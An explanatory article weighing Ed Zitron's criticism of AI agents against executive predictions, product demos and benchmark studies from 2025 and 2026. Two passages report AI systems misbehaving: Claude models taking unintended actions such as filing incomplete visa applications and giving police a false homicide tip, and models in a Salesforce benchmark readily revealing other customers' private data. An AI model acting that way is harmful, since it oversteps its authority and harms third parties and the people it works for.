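# Ed Zitron on AI Agents: Demos, Reliability and Commercial Viability

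## What were AI agents supposed to do in 2025, and what happened that year?

Ed Zitron is an English writer and podcaster, and one of the most outspoken critics of the AI industry. He writes the newsletter Where's Your Ed At, hosts the podcast Better Offline and runs a public relations firm, EZPR. Zitron says in *About Where's Your Ed At* that the newsletter has 105,000 subscribers. Opinions of him differ widely. Tsai (2026), in *Ed Zitron’s AI Predictions*, quotes the programmer Dan Luu, who calls Zitron "the most widely cited AI skeptic I've seen", and the blogger Nick Heer, who complains that Zitron's default position on AI is "more-or-less that it has little use".

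Since early 2025, Zitron has repeatedly discussed AI agents. AI companies presented them as the next step after chatbots, saying agents would do work rather than just answer questions. Several of the industry's most prominent executives expected agents to start doing so in 2025.

### How an agent works, and what the word came to mean

The agents in this dispute run on large language models (LLMs), the kind of program behind ChatGPT. Engineers train an LLM on an enormous body of text, from which it learns to estimate how likely each possible next piece of text is. It then writes one piece at a time, based on everything before it. On its own, an LLM can only produce text, so it can explain how to book a restaurant table but can't book one.

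Developers make an agent by connecting a model to ordinary software that acts on what the model writes. The model receives a goal and a list of tools, such as a web browser, a search engine or a machine that runs code. It then writes an action, such as a search for restaurants open on Friday. The software runs the search and returns the result to the model, which uses it to choose the next action, perhaps opening one restaurant's booking page. This repeats until the model marks the job as finished or reaches a limit on time or cost. In *2025*, a review of the year, software developer Willison (2025) defines an agent as "an LLM that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A coding agent writes a program, runs it, checks the output and tries again.

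Zitron does not dispute that definition. In August 2025, in Where's Your Ed At, he quoted a similar one from Max Woolf, a writer who works with LLMs daily: "a workflow where the LLM can make its own decisions". In Woolf's example, a developer tells the model that it may search the web if it needs to, and the model can then decide to search. Zitron complains that "agent" has since become "a mythical creature", a "totally autonomous AI that can do an entire job".

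Zitron's picture of the agent as an autonomous worker matches how companies described their products. Salesforce, which sells software for managing customers and sales, offers businesses "digital workers that require little to no supervision". In November 2024 its chief executive, Marc Benioff, made a similar pitch in Time, the magazine he owns. Benioff (2024), in *How the Rise of New Digital Workers Will Lead to an Unlimited*, described "digital labor that performs tasks autonomously" and imagined a retailer whose agents answer customers, watch the stock, reorder it and arrange the shipping, "all without human intervention". Further down its page, Salesforce describes an agent handing a frustrated customer to a human, and advises buyers to test and monitor their digital workers much as a supervisor reviews staff. But the image of the agent as an employee stuck, and it spread well beyond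 Salesforce. In January 2025 Axios' *AI+* (2025) complained that AI creators and business leaders kept calling agents "AI workers" or "AI employees", which would muddle the debate about jobs.

Woolf's definition depends on whether the programmer or the model chooses the next step, while marketers use "agent" to mean software that finishes a job without supervision. Software can fully meet Woolf's definition and still be useless for unsupervised work, and much of the argument about 2025 came from people judging the same software by different standards.

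### The predictions

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made the most quoted prediction, which was also the most guarded. In *Reflections*, a blog post of 6 January, Altman (2025) wrote that 2025 "may" be the year when the first AI agents "join the workforce" and make a material difference to what companies produce. People who repeated the prediction tended to drop the "may". NDTV (2025) quoted the sentence correctly but opened its report by announcing that agents "will" join the workforce by 2025. Altman had partly invited this by declaring without hedging, in the sentence just before, that OpenAI was "now confident" it knew how to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system as capable as a person across most kinds of work.

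Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, was more definite. On 21 January, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, he told an interviewer that 2025 would be the year ChatGPT went from answering questions to "doing things in the real world for you". Axios' *2025 is the year of AI agents, OpenAI CPO says* (2025) reports that his examples included filling out forms and getting restaurant reservations, of which he said: "We're going to be able to do that, no question." Two days later OpenAI released Operator, an agent that works a web browser, as a "research preview". Axios' *AI+* (2025) described it as offering only slightly easier ways to buy concert tickets and order groceries. At a conference in Las Vegas on 11 March, Weil described a larger role for ChatGPT. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Product Chief Says ChatGPT Will Become Agentic in 2025* (2025) quotes him as saying that "you can just have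 it go off and do a bunch of work", and reports that he looked forward to people running many agents at once.

Benioff spoke as if the change had already happened. According to Axios' *Salesforce chief predicts today's CEOs will be the last with all-human workforces* (2025), he said at Davos on 22 January that today's chief executives are likely the last to "manage a workforce of only human beings". As evidence he cited his company's product, Agentforce, which he said had made support staff so productive that he was thinking of moving some of them into sales. On a panel at the same meeting he left out the "likely". HCAMag's *We are the last CEOs who are only going to be managing* quotes him as saying, "From this point forward, we will be managing not only human workers but also ...". In its annual results a month later, Salesforce (2025) quoted Benioff as saying that no company was better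 placed to lead "the digital labor revolution".

In *The Generative AI Con*, a February 2025 newsletter, Zitron answered that people like Benioff say such things "to pump up their stocks". He offers no proof of that motive, but Benioff clearly had a commercial interest, since he was forecasting demand for something he had begun selling the previous September.

Many people at Davos also had doubts. Axios' *Fierce debate at Davos over AI's business value* (2025) reported that Microsoft and Google had just cut the price of their business chatbots after finding that companies would not pay an extra $20 or $30 per employee per month for gains nobody had yet defined. Julie Sweet, chief executive of the consultancy Accenture, said that without close management AI was giving workers more "coffee time". Aidan Gomez, who runs the model developer Cohere, blamed customers, saying the technology was ready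 but companies were giving it tasks that were too easy.

### The verdicts at the end of the year

The best-known assessment, "Why A.I. Didn't Transform Our Lives in 2025", by the computer scientist Cal Newport in The New Yorker, concluded that agents had failed to live up to their hype. *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?*, Newport's summary of the article, grants that coding agents were impressive but finds no equivalent for other kinds of work. It says the general-purpose products fell "laughably short" of taking over major parts of anyone's job. In his example, ChatGPT Agent, a later OpenAI product, spent fourteen minutes failing to select a value from a drop-down menu on a real estate website. The example shows an agent stuck on a form, the kind of chore Weil had said "no question" about, though one anecdote can't establish a failure rate.

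Newport is less reliable on coding agents. He writes that Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex had become adept "in previous years", and treats them as the reason for optimism going into 2025. But Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025, and OpenAI launched the cloud version of Codex that May, according to Willison's chronology. So the agents Newport treats as an exception largely arrived during the year he dismisses.

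Newport also cites two other doubters, who disagree with each other more than he suggests. Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of LLMs, told him that the companies were building "clumsy tools on top of clumsy tools" and that the underlying technology would never deliver what they had promised. Newport adds that Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, "implicitly agreed". Karpathy's criticism was milder. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, an interview Patel published in October 2025, he objected to "over-prediction" in the industry and proposed calling this the decade of agents instead of the year. Unlike Marcus, he called the remaining problems "tractable".

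Karpathy was using a demanding definition of an agent, which he said should be "almost like an employee or an intern that you would hire". He said people don't give an intern's work to Claude or Codex "because they just don't work". In his view, the models lacked intelligence, were poor at operating a computer, and could not learn something on the job and keep it. He presented his ten-year estimate as a hunch, saying that after about fifteen years of watching predictions in the field, "it just feels like a decade to me".

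Karpathy had also worked on an earlier, failed attempt at OpenAI. As part of a project called Universe, he helped build an agent that operated web pages with a keyboard and mouse, without a language model underneath. An agent that starts by hitting keys more or less at random almost never succeeds, so it has almost nothing to learn from, and training uses computing power without improving it. Today's agents do better because developers build them on top of an LLM, which already has a usable representation of the world. Karpathy thought other parts might still be missing.

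News coverage made Karpathy sound more dismissive than he was. Fortune (2025) highlighted "the models are not there" and "It's slop", but in the same interview he called Claude and Codex "extremely impressive" and said he used them every day. In a follow-up post, which Martin (2025) quotes at length in *Salesforce Says Agents Are Here, OpenAI Founder Says They’re Not*, he explained that he objected to "overshooting the tooling". He wanted an agent that works in pieces small enough for him to follow and asks when it is unsure, rather than one that disappears for 20 minutes and returns with 1,000 lines of code.

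When an audience at Salesforce's conference that autumn heard that only about 12,000 of the company's 150,000 customers had adopted Agentforce, Benioff still defended it as the fastest-growing product in the company's history. Both could be true because the product was only a year old. Robert Sösemann, an architect at the consultancy Aquiva Labs who had been building agents for about two years, told Martin that most were still too unreliable for companies to trust them with money or critical operations.

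Simon Willison, the developer whose definition of an agent appears above, replied to Karpathy in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (Willison, 2025). He agreed that agents able to replace a human "definitely" weren't happening in 2025, but said that coding agents that run tools in a loop "are here already". At the start of the year he had predicted that agents would not happen, partly because he thought nobody would solve the models' gullibility. In December he marked that prediction "half right". The magic assistant that does anything you ask had not appeared, but agents for coding and for searching the web had turned out "extraordinarily useful". His evidence is his own daily use, so it shows that the tools worked for an expert who knew how to check them, but not how often they worked for other people.

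Agents probably did better at coding than at restaurant bookings partly because of how their models were trained. From late 2024 the AI companies trained their models heavily on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and code puzzles. Willison credits this with making models much better at planning several steps and using tools along the way. A coding agent can still check some of its work in use, by running its program and seeing any errors, while a travel site gives an agent much vaguer feedback.

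Altman's prediction was more accurate than its reputation suggests. The first agents did join one trade, and they improved markedly from late 2025, though none of these year-end verdicts shows that they had materially changed what companies produced. Weil's description fits coding and search, but agents were weakest at the everyday chores he mentioned. Benioff's prediction is harder to judge, because chief executives could go on managing software alongside people for years without agreement on whether the software counts as a worker.

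Zitron would give agents less credit than that. Agents "don't work at all", he wrote in August 2025, and he told readers to respond to any mention of coding by asking how autonomous the tools really were. That is a fair question because even the coding agents that Willison could start and forget about finished by filing a pull request, a proposed change that a developer would normally review before accepting.

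Zitron argues that the word "agent" is misleading because it lets companies sell a more expensive chatbot as though it were an employee. He wrote in Where's Your Ed At that "probabilistic models are a horrible means of taking precise actions", which is why he thinks the products fail, and users who must keep checking an agent's work have not handed that work over. He also argues that the business cannot make money, because OpenAI and Anthropic burn billions of dollars a year and he sees nothing in computing-intensive products such as Operator that would bring either company closer to a profit.

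## Why does Zitron say the products sold as agents are not agents?

In *The Hater's Guide To The AI Bubble* (July 2025), Zitron called the word "agent" one of the worst frauds he had seen in his career, even counting the metaverse. He argued that nobody sells the autonomous worker the word suggests, so every company using it is trying to mislead.

Zitron called Agentforce "a god damn chatbot platform" whose bots can sometimes fetch information from other programs. Glean, which sells a search tool for a company's own documents, and ServiceNow, which sells software for running office processes, were also advertising agents. Zitron described theirs as chatbots joined to if-this-then-that rules that trigger events in other software through APIs, which programs use to send each other requests. He doesn't count this as taking action, "because that is not what LLMs can do".

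That last step is the weak part of the argument. Most business software acts by sending requests to other software, which is how an online travel site books a flight. Woolf's definition depends on whether the model or a programmer's rule chooses the request. A product that opens a refund form whenever a message contains "refund" is ordinary automation with a chatbot in front, but it would be an agent if the model read the message and decided whether to open the form, look up the order or ask a question. By Zitron's description, Glean's and ServiceNow's products are ordinary automation, but he doesn't show how either product chooses its steps.

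He also makes an exception for coding agents, which weakens the rest of his case. He wrote that they come closer than any other kind to being agents. They can list the jobs a software project needs, write the code and send it to GitHub, the site where programmers store and share their work, and you can let them run whatever task seems right. An LLM that does this is taking actions it has chosen. Zitron adds that coding agents aren't intelligent and make a mess when left alone, but an agent can work badly and still be an agent. He also treats poor performance as evidence that a product isn't an agent when he discusses Agentforce, supporting his claim that Salesforce doesn't sell agents with Salesforce's research on how often agents fail.

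By 2026, Zitron had shifted much of his case to the claim that these products do ordinary things under a grand name, though he still called "agent" "an intentional act of deception" in *I Will Never Respect A Website*. He cited Dave McCann, an IBM manager who had told Business Insider about a collection of agents that scans his calendar for client meetings and drafts ten things he needs to know before each one. McCann said three or four staff members used to spend hours on this. Zitron replied that an LLM was summarizing documents, as chatbots always have, and suggested that readers replace "agent" with "app" throughout the article. The replacement works rather well, because nothing in McCann's description requires the model to choose its own steps. A program could read the calendar and request the same summary every morning.

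The swap works less well on OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own computers. Zitron says it amounts to sending reminders and transcribing messages, but the uses he lists from its showcase page also include checking incoming mail and removing spam. Software that does this is taking actions, which is hard to reconcile with his earlier claim that LLMs can't. His main objection is that people describe these uses as magical. He writes that he would otherwise have no quarrel with them, and calls them boring and potentially useful, though he says they can require a dedicated Mac Mini and hundreds of dollars a day in model fees.

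Zitron is more persuasive when he argues that users still do much of the work. Alex Heath, a technology reporter, told Wired that he dictates his ideas to Claude Cowork, an Anthropic product, which writes a first draft of his newsletter. Heath had first connected it to his email, calendar and notes and written detailed instructions on his style. After each draft he spends up to 30 minutes asking for revisions. He estimates that he now spends 30 to 40 percent less time writing. Zitron replied that Heath hasn't automated anything, because he still has to maintain the connections, check the quotes and prompt the model repeatedly. Zitron also doubts that Heath saves any time, though he has no measurements to support this. Even if Heath's estimate is right, he is supervising the product closely, whereas Salesforce had offered "digital workers" that need hardly any supervision.

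### Operator

Operator, the browser agent OpenAI released in January 2025, easily fits Woolf's definition, but it disappointed many of the people who tried it. It was first available to American subscribers to ChatGPT Pro, which cost $200 a month. Keegan (2025), in *OpenAI's "Operator" is here to slowly take over your computer*, stressed how slow it was.

Operator looked at screenshots of a web page and clicked and typed as a person would, so it could use sites that offered no API. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, described OpenAI's demonstration, in which the presenters asked for a table for two at seven at a restaurant called Beretta. The booking site had nothing at seven, so Operator offered 6:15 or 7:45 and asked which to take. It also asked for approval before any step it couldn't reverse, such as completing a booking.

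Users had to take over to log in or enter payment details. For email and other tasks that OpenAI considered high risk, Operator paused unless the user kept its tab in view. OpenAI added these interruptions because an agent that misreads a page can email the wrong person. They made Operator safer but much less able to work unattended.

Early users of Operator had mixed results. One gave it a photo of a bill, and it handled everything except the card details. Another asked it to book a train on Amtrak's website and it failed, although people replied that they usually fail there too. A third said that it kept missing buttons by a few pixels and that he had used it only once. Mowshowitz, who had been too busy to test it himself, judged from such reports that Operator was mostly at the stage where you could use it but it was easier not to. He expected it to be far more useful by the end of the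 year.

Mowshowitz also thought people would supervise an agent less as they got used to it. They would check the first few grocery baskets carefully, then glance at the total, and by the twentieth they wouldn't look at all. But one of his readers argued that checking every item and quantity in a finished basket is harder than filling it yourself. That objection applies to any agent people can't yet trust, and Mowshowitz's prediction depends on the agent being right many times in a row.

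In February, Zitron wrote that Operator rarely managed to finish in minutes what would take a person seconds. That spring, in *Reality Check*, he cited reporting from The Information that Operator struggled to compare financial products, and that pop-ups, logins and requests for an email address or phone number tripped up agents of this kind. He thought most of the internet fit that description. This is a good argument against Operator as a product, but it counts against calling Operator a chatbot, because a chatbot doesn't open web pages and so can't get stuck on a pop-up.

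In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a larger product that incorporated Operator. It came from the Operator team and the team behind Deep Research, a tool that browses the web and writes a report. Members of both teams said in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Just Released ChatGPT Agent, Its Most Powerful Agent Yet* that the new product could also run commands on a computer and use a customer's Google Drive or GitHub account, and that all its tools shared the same files.

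Casey Newton, who writes the technology newsletter Platformer, had found Deep Research most useful on subjects he knew well. Zitron objected that people hire a researcher to tell them what they don't know. He checked the sources in one of Newton's examples, a report on how publishers could benefit from a network of linked social media sites. The report cited the same article from the trade publication Digiday eight times in a few paragraphs, and elsewhere it relied on forum posts.

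### The ChatGPT agent demo

Some of Zitron's best examples come from OpenAI's launch demonstration. By his account, the agent spent about 21 minutes planning a wedding trip and produced some destinations, a vague calendar and a few suits. The presenters then showed an itinerary for visiting every major league baseball stadium, which the agent had made earlier in 23 minutes. Its map left out every stadium on the East Coast, including Yankee Stadium and Fenway Park, and put one in the middle of the Gulf of Mexico.

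Companies often prepare examples in advance, which lets them choose what the audience sees. If an agent completes a task one time in five, a presenter who tries it ten times has almost a 90 percent chance of getting at least one success to show, and the audience never learns about the other attempts. A single live success is only slightly better evidence, because an agent that fails half the time will still succeed on stage half the time. To be fairly confident that an agent fails less than three times in a hundred, you would have to watch it succeed about a hundred times in a row.

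A demo does prove that an agent can do something at least once, on that website and with that request. It can also show how long the job takes, unless someone has sped up the video. One early user's clip of Operator booking a restaurant, which Mowshowitz discussed, ran at four times normal speed.

A failure in a prepared demo is more informative than a success, because companies don't choose bad examples on purpose. OpenAI could have shown a different result, so either better maps were hard to get or nobody checked this one. Zitron was right to treat the failure as significant, but it was only one map, and it showed an agent doing a job badly.

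### Agentforce and the mock-ups

The ballpark map came from working software, but some of Salesforce's advertising for Agentforce showed things that its customers' software could not yet do. Businesses use Agentforce to build agents that draw on the company's records and deal with customers or staff, usually in a chat window.

Bloomberg Law's *Salesforce Touts AI Promise Over Reality in SaaSpocalypse Fight* (22 May 2026) compared a promotional video from October 2025 with the service patients got at University of Chicago Medicine. In the video, patients use Agentforce to refill prescriptions, book appointments and get parking tips. Patients who phoned the hospital system reached a keypad menu and then a human scheduler. The hospital system's chatbot was still in testing, and most visitors to the website couldn't see it.

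Salesforce had been vague about the timing from the start. In the subheading of its June 2025 press release, *University of Chicago Medicine Taps Agentforce for Patient Support*, it promised that the hospital system would "soon" handle refills and appointments "autonomously". Further down, it wrote only that the hospital system was "exploring" how to use the technology to guide patients through their care.

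The Bloomberg investigation found similar gaps at two other customers, and Gizmodo's *Salesforce Has an AI Vaporware Problem* describes them in more detail. In a stage presentation by Williams-Sonoma, a kitchenware and furniture retailer, an AI phone operator helped a customer buy something she had seen online. About six months later, the company's phone line wasn't using Agentforce. Its technology chief said the presentation had shown "possibilities" and that he hoped to have the features running by the holidays.

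In a video made with Finnair, an agent tells a passenger whose flight has been cancelled that it has found another at two o'clock, and offers to confirm it. Finnair's *Meet Sisu*, the airline's page about its real assistant, says that Sisu cannot change a booking or make a purchase. It can explain how to make the change and direct the passenger to the right page or a member of staff, which is useful, but the agent in the video offers to make the change itself. Salesforce's *Finnair’s Finnish hospitality shines with Agentforce's 24/7 support* likewise says Agentforce will be able to act on bookings "in the future", although it reports that AI agents resolve 80 percent of customer service questions in chat.

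Benioff replied that technology companies often advertise what is coming, and that Salesforce always makes clear when a product isn't available yet. "Whatever technology we have ever marketed, we have always delivered," he said, according to PYMNTS's *Salesforce CEO Defends AI Ads as Standard Tech Marketing*. This claim can only be true if "delivered" means that Salesforce sells the technology, whether or not it works for the customers in its advertisements.

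Another Salesforce executive, Madhav Thattai, told Bloomberg that success with the more advanced uses depends as much on a customer's processes and internal compliance as on the technology. Zitron, in *Revenge of The Business Idiot*, treated this as blaming the customer. He wrote that Salesforce had been marketing products that "don't actually exist" and that in a rational society the financial regulator would investigate. Bloomberg made the narrower claim that customers weren't yet widely using what the presentations showed. Its anonymous sources blamed both product glitches and trouble getting compliance departments' approval, so Thattai was at least partly right. A hospital has good reasons to be slow to let software refill prescriptions, but getting that approval is much of the work, and the video didn't show it.

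Other customers were using Agentforce. The Next Web's *29,000 Agentforce deals and a 30 per cent stock decline* (2026) reports that the city of Kyle, Texas, had used it for more than 12,000 requests from residents since March 2025, resolving nearly 90 percent on first contact. Williams-Sonoma had an assistant on its website, called Olive, to help customers plan meals and find products. Even the Chicago hospital system had launched a web chat agent for everyday questions about parking and clinic availability, though Bloomberg found that few visitors could see it.

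"Chatbot platform" is a rude but reasonable description of Olive and Sisu, which mainly answer questions, though Sisu can also open a case asking Finnair's staff to update a member's details. Holmes and McLaughlin, in *Salesforce Executives Say Trust in Large Language Models Has Declined*, report that Salesforce executives were telling customers Agentforce sometimes works better when it relies less on LLMs. If programmers' rules replace choices the model used to make, the product becomes less of an agent by Woolf's definition, even if it works better.

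In October 2025, Salesforce also added "Agentforce" to the names of about two dozen products, so that Sales Cloud, its main sales software, became Agentforce Sales. Less than a year later it was Sales Cloud again, according to *Salesforce drops ‘Agentforce’ from product names* (Dina, 2026). This supports Zitron's view that the label was used for marketing, though it doesn't prove that Salesforce set out to deceive anyone. However, his description of the product as a chatbot is becoming dated. *Salesforce agents gain a runtime that pursues goals over weeks, not chats* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Salesforce had seven ready-made agents for work such as sales and customer service, six of them generally available. Salesforce was also giving its agents the means to pursue a goal for weeks, and if they can do that, "chatbot" no longer describes them.

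## How unreliable were agents, and how far have they improved?

Zitron's technical argument is that models which work by probability can't be trusted with precise actions. A model can handle the same request well one day and badly the next, and it never entirely stops hallucinating (presenting false output as fact). In Where's Your Ed At in August 2025, he called AI "inconsistent and unreliable by definition" and complained that it forces people to be "ever-vigilant". Buyers expect payroll software, by contrast, to be right every time, and it is deterministic, so the same hours and rates produce the same salary every month.

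The premise is true, but you can't infer from it how often an agent will go wrong. A model can put nearly all its probability on the right action and almost never make a mistake. Developers can also remove most of the randomness by making a model always pick its most likely next piece of text, but a model that has a refund policy wrong will then get it wrong every time. A business mostly needs to know the error rate and whether anything catches the errors before they do damage.

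### How errors add up

Many people's doubts about agents rest on a short calculation. Suppose a job takes n steps, the agent gets each step right with probability p, the steps are independent, and one mistake ruins the job. The agent then finishes correctly with probability pⁿ. At 95 percent per step, it would complete a 20-step job only 36 percent of the time. At 99 percent per step, it would complete the job 82 percent of the time. To reach 95 percent on the whole job, it would need about 99.7 percent on each step. Even at 99 percent per step, it would fail a 200-step job about seven times in eight.

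This assumes that every mistake is final, which is rarely true of human work. If an agent with a 5 percent error rate catches and repairs four in five of its mistakes, it is back at 99 percent accuracy per step and 82 percent overall, even though the underlying model is no more accurate.

Coding agents can do this by running their programs and fixing the errors that appear. In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, Luu recalls that Zitron once argued that hallucinations wouldn't improve, which would have capped AI at its 2024 performance. Luu had pointed out in 2024 that AI could write code "halfway decently" if you ran it in a loop until the code compiled and the tests passed. Coding agents later worked in much this way.

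Checking has limits. A program can pass all its tests and still do something the customer never asked for, and a model that has misread a request may approve its own misreading. An agent that notices a mistake in a file can rewrite it, but some actions can't be undone. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) summarizes an October report in which Anthropic described unintended actions by its Claude models during tests and internal use, including submitting incomplete visa applications through a State Department website and giving Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide.

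The assumption of independence is also doubtful. An agent may handle nineteen websites without trouble but get stuck every time on the same drop-down menu on a twentieth. The calculation then underestimates its success on the easy sites, and trying again won't help on the hard one. The formula helps show why long jobs are difficult, but it can't replace measurements.

### The two studies Zitron relied on

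Zitron's main figures came from Salesforce. He wrote that agents succeed on around 58 percent of "single-step tasks" and 35 percent of "multi-step tasks", and he took the multi-step category to cover most tasks. The percentages are real, but Salesforce didn't divide the tasks by number of steps.

They come from *CRMArena-Pro* (Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2025), which tests how well agents handle customer records, sales and price quotes. The researchers, who work for Salesforce, filled a working copy of its software with tens of thousands of invented records. They wrote 100 questions for each of 19 kinds of task in two imaginary companies, one selling to businesses and one to consumers. Nine models tried to answer by searching the records. Most of the professionals who tried the two set-ups found them realistic.

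In the "single-turn" version, the user gives the agent everything it needs in one message. The agent can still run many searches before it answers, so a single turn may involve many steps. In the "multi-turn" version, another LLM plays a user who reveals the details gradually, and the agent has to ask for whatever is missing. Zitron took his description from The Register, which had described the easier, single-turn version as tasks that need only a single step.

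The drop from 58 to 35 percent therefore mostly reflects agents not asking enough questions, rather than errors compounding over a long job. Huang and colleagues examined 20 failures by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model overall, and found that in nine the agent hadn't collected all the information it needed. The two figures also come from different imaginary companies. Gemini fell from 58 to 30 percent at the consumer company and from 54 to 35 percent at the business one, so the drop at the consumer company alone is larger than the one Zitron used.

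Scores also varied widely by type of work. In the single-turn version, Gemini got 83 and 90 percent on tasks that involved following a company's set procedures, but about 35 percent on tasks that required finding and interpreting information in emails, call transcripts and help articles. The confidentiality results, which Zitron did not cite, would have strongly supported his argument. Unless the researchers told them to protect sensitive information, the models almost never refused to reveal it, including other customers' phone numbers and orders. When explicitly told to protect it, Gemini still refused only about 24 percent of the time, and it did slightly worse at its ordinary work.

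The study supports Zitron's view that companies couldn't let the agents of early 2025 deal with customers unsupervised. It is weaker evidence about Agentforce, because the researchers tested general-purpose models with a simple set of search tools, and all of those models are now well out of date.

The other main study Zitron cites, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), measured how fast programmers worked with and without AI. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, recruited 16 experienced programmers to work on 246 real tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each task. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI. The programmers had expected AI to save them 24 percent of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20 percent.

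This is good evidence for Zitron's complaint about vigilance, since the programmers rejected more than half of what the AI produced and spent time checking and cleaning up the rest. It's also a reason to be cautious about testimonials, including the favorable ones below. But the trial tested experts on code they already knew, and newcomers might have gained more from the help. The experts also mostly used tools from before the improvements of late 2025.

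When METR tried to repeat the trial, programmers were increasingly unwilling to work without AI, even for pay, and held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. *We Are Changing Our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) reported that, among those who took part, programmers from the first trial were about 18 percent faster with AI and new recruits about 4 percent faster, though both results were also consistent with no speedup. METR thought the true gain was probably larger, because the people and tasks that benefited most were the most likely to be missing. The follow-up therefore isn't a reliable measure of how much time AI saves, but it makes the first trial's 19 percent slowdown a poor guide to 2026.

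### What improved

When OpenAI released its agent Operator in January 2025, it reported that Operator completed 38 percent of the tasks in OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer work such as editing a spreadsheet or changing a setting. People completed about 72 percent. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* (March 2026) reported 75 percent on a corrected version of the test. Agents had roughly caught up with the human testers in fourteen months, but a product that fails one computer task in four still needs someone watching it.

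*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) comes closer to testing whether agents can be "digital workers". It gave agents projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, and counted how often the result was at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects, which is close to Zitron's "don't work at all". In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for its Claude Fable 5.2. At that rate an agent works some of the time, but a client who relied on it without checking its work would still usually be disappointed.

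In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI estimated that agents completed 46 percent of its own staff's two-to-four-hour research tasks without help in October, up from 23 percent in March. Success ranged from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users, so the average is little help in deciding which jobs to give agents. People also give agents harder work as they improve, so the fact that this 46 percent is lower than Salesforce's 58 doesn't show that agents have become worse.

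Programmers noticed the biggest change at the end of 2025. In January, Willison (2026) called the arrival of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Opus 4.5 an "inflection point", when models got slightly better and "a whole bunch of much harder coding problems" opened up. The compounding calculation suggests how a slight improvement could have that effect, since raising per-step reliability from 95 to 99 percent more than doubles the number of 20-step jobs an agent can finish.

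Andrej Karpathy, who had publicly expressed strong doubts about agents in October 2025, had changed his mind by February 2026. In a post that Willison (2026) quoted that month, he wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". He noted "a number of asterisks", but thought agents could now get through large, long tasks. His earlier doubts make this stronger evidence than an enthusiast's praise.

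Others described how their own work had changed. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, said in a post quoted by Willison (2025) that a year earlier Claude had struggled to write simple commands and could work for only seconds or minutes at a time. By the time of the post, it had written every line of the 259 pull requests he had completed in 30 days. In *November Inflection* (2026), an essay on the software developer Martin Fowler's website, a programmer of almost four decades recalls writing their last line of code by hand in late 2025. Neither account shows how much correction the agents needed. Cherny's figure counts completed pull requests, however many attempts each took.

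According to AI Forecast Ledger, Ars Technica reported in October 2026 on a study that found coding agents produced more code but not more finished software, because human review became the bottleneck.

### Doing it right every time

None of these scores shows whether an agent that succeeds at a task today will succeed at it tomorrow. An agent that averages 90 percent might succeed every time on nine tasks in ten and always fail the tenth, so a company could keep the tenth for its staff. Or it might have a one-in-ten chance of failing at any task, and would then complete eight repetitions without a mistake only 43 percent of the time. The second agent is much harder to use unsupervised, because nobody knows which results to check.

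Yao and colleagues (2024) built this distinction into *τ-bench*, a test in which agents serve simulated customers of a shop and an airline. GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model, completed fewer than half of the tasks on average. Its chance of completing the same shop task in all eight attempts was below 25 percent.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 14 models were consistent over repeated runs, whether they coped with small changes to a task, whether their confidence matched their results, and how much harm their errors could do. It found that reliability had improved only slightly while average ability rose much faster. This supports Zitron's premise more directly than the Salesforce figures do, because the paper measures the inconsistency he complains about and includes much newer models. It came out in February 2026, so it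 doesn't cover models released since then.

### Zitron's forecasts

Zitron not only called agents unreliable but repeatedly said that the models had stopped improving. In summer 2024 he wrote that generative AI "is peaking, if it hasn't already peaked" and couldn't do much more than it was already doing. That December he said its products had "effectively been trapped in amber for over a year". In July 2025 he wrote that agents don't work and never will. In January 2026, soon after the releases that had changed Karpathy's mind, he said models were "basically the same as they were a year ago".

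The Argument's *AI's biggest critic has lost the plot*, published in spring 2026, treats the first of these forecasts rather generously. In 2024, it was reasonable to wonder whether bigger models would pay off, and Zitron was right that the AI companies depended on rapid improvement. But he wrote that progress had "unquestionably slowed", and by almost every measure it then sped up. The article also objects that he was still citing studies from 2024 and 2025 of much weaker models. That's a fair criticism of his writing in 2026, but the Salesforce study was only three months old when he cited it in August 2025.

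Zitron had also complained that nobody could name the tasks agents do: "What tasks, exactly? Who knows!" The article in The Argument responded with a list of jobs given to Claude, which had reproduced academic papers, worked out which books in a set were missing from a school library and where to buy them cheaply, and identified the soccer club that practices at a local recreation center. These are one person's examples, but several are the kind of everyday chore that agents failed at in 2025.

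Luu's review is harsher, concluding that Zitron had been wrong on "roughly everything" and that his reasoning was wrong too. Luu asked ChatGPT for a list of Zitron's predictions, without favoring right or wrong ones, then looked at the original posts and removed untestable predictions. ChatGPT's selection is not a proper sample, many of the predictions concern money rather than capability, and Luu says that his post almost certainly contains errors. He did try to be fair, leaving out a widely mocked prediction about OpenAI's collapse because Zitron had written that the company would either collapse or raise much more money, and it did the latter.

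Zitron dismisses benchmarks as "rigged" because companies train their models to do well on them. That objection doesn't help him much against Luu, who also thinks many popular AI tests are flawed and relies more on what he can do with the models. Luu spent only minutes of his own time getting agents to build a fast new text-search tool tuned to his computer. He estimates that hiring experts to build it would once have cost at least a million dollars.

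Luu notes that Zitron admitted to limited improvement in mid-2026. In a 2026 interview, IT Brew's *Ed Zitron on AI bubbles, government subsidies, and more*, he said that models "might be better at coding", but he still thought they could do basically the same things as a year earlier. Heer reports in *How Accurate Have Ed Zitron’s Predictions Been?* that when Vanity Fair asked Zitron about his wrong predictions since 2024, he brushed the question off by saying he had learned a lot in those two years.

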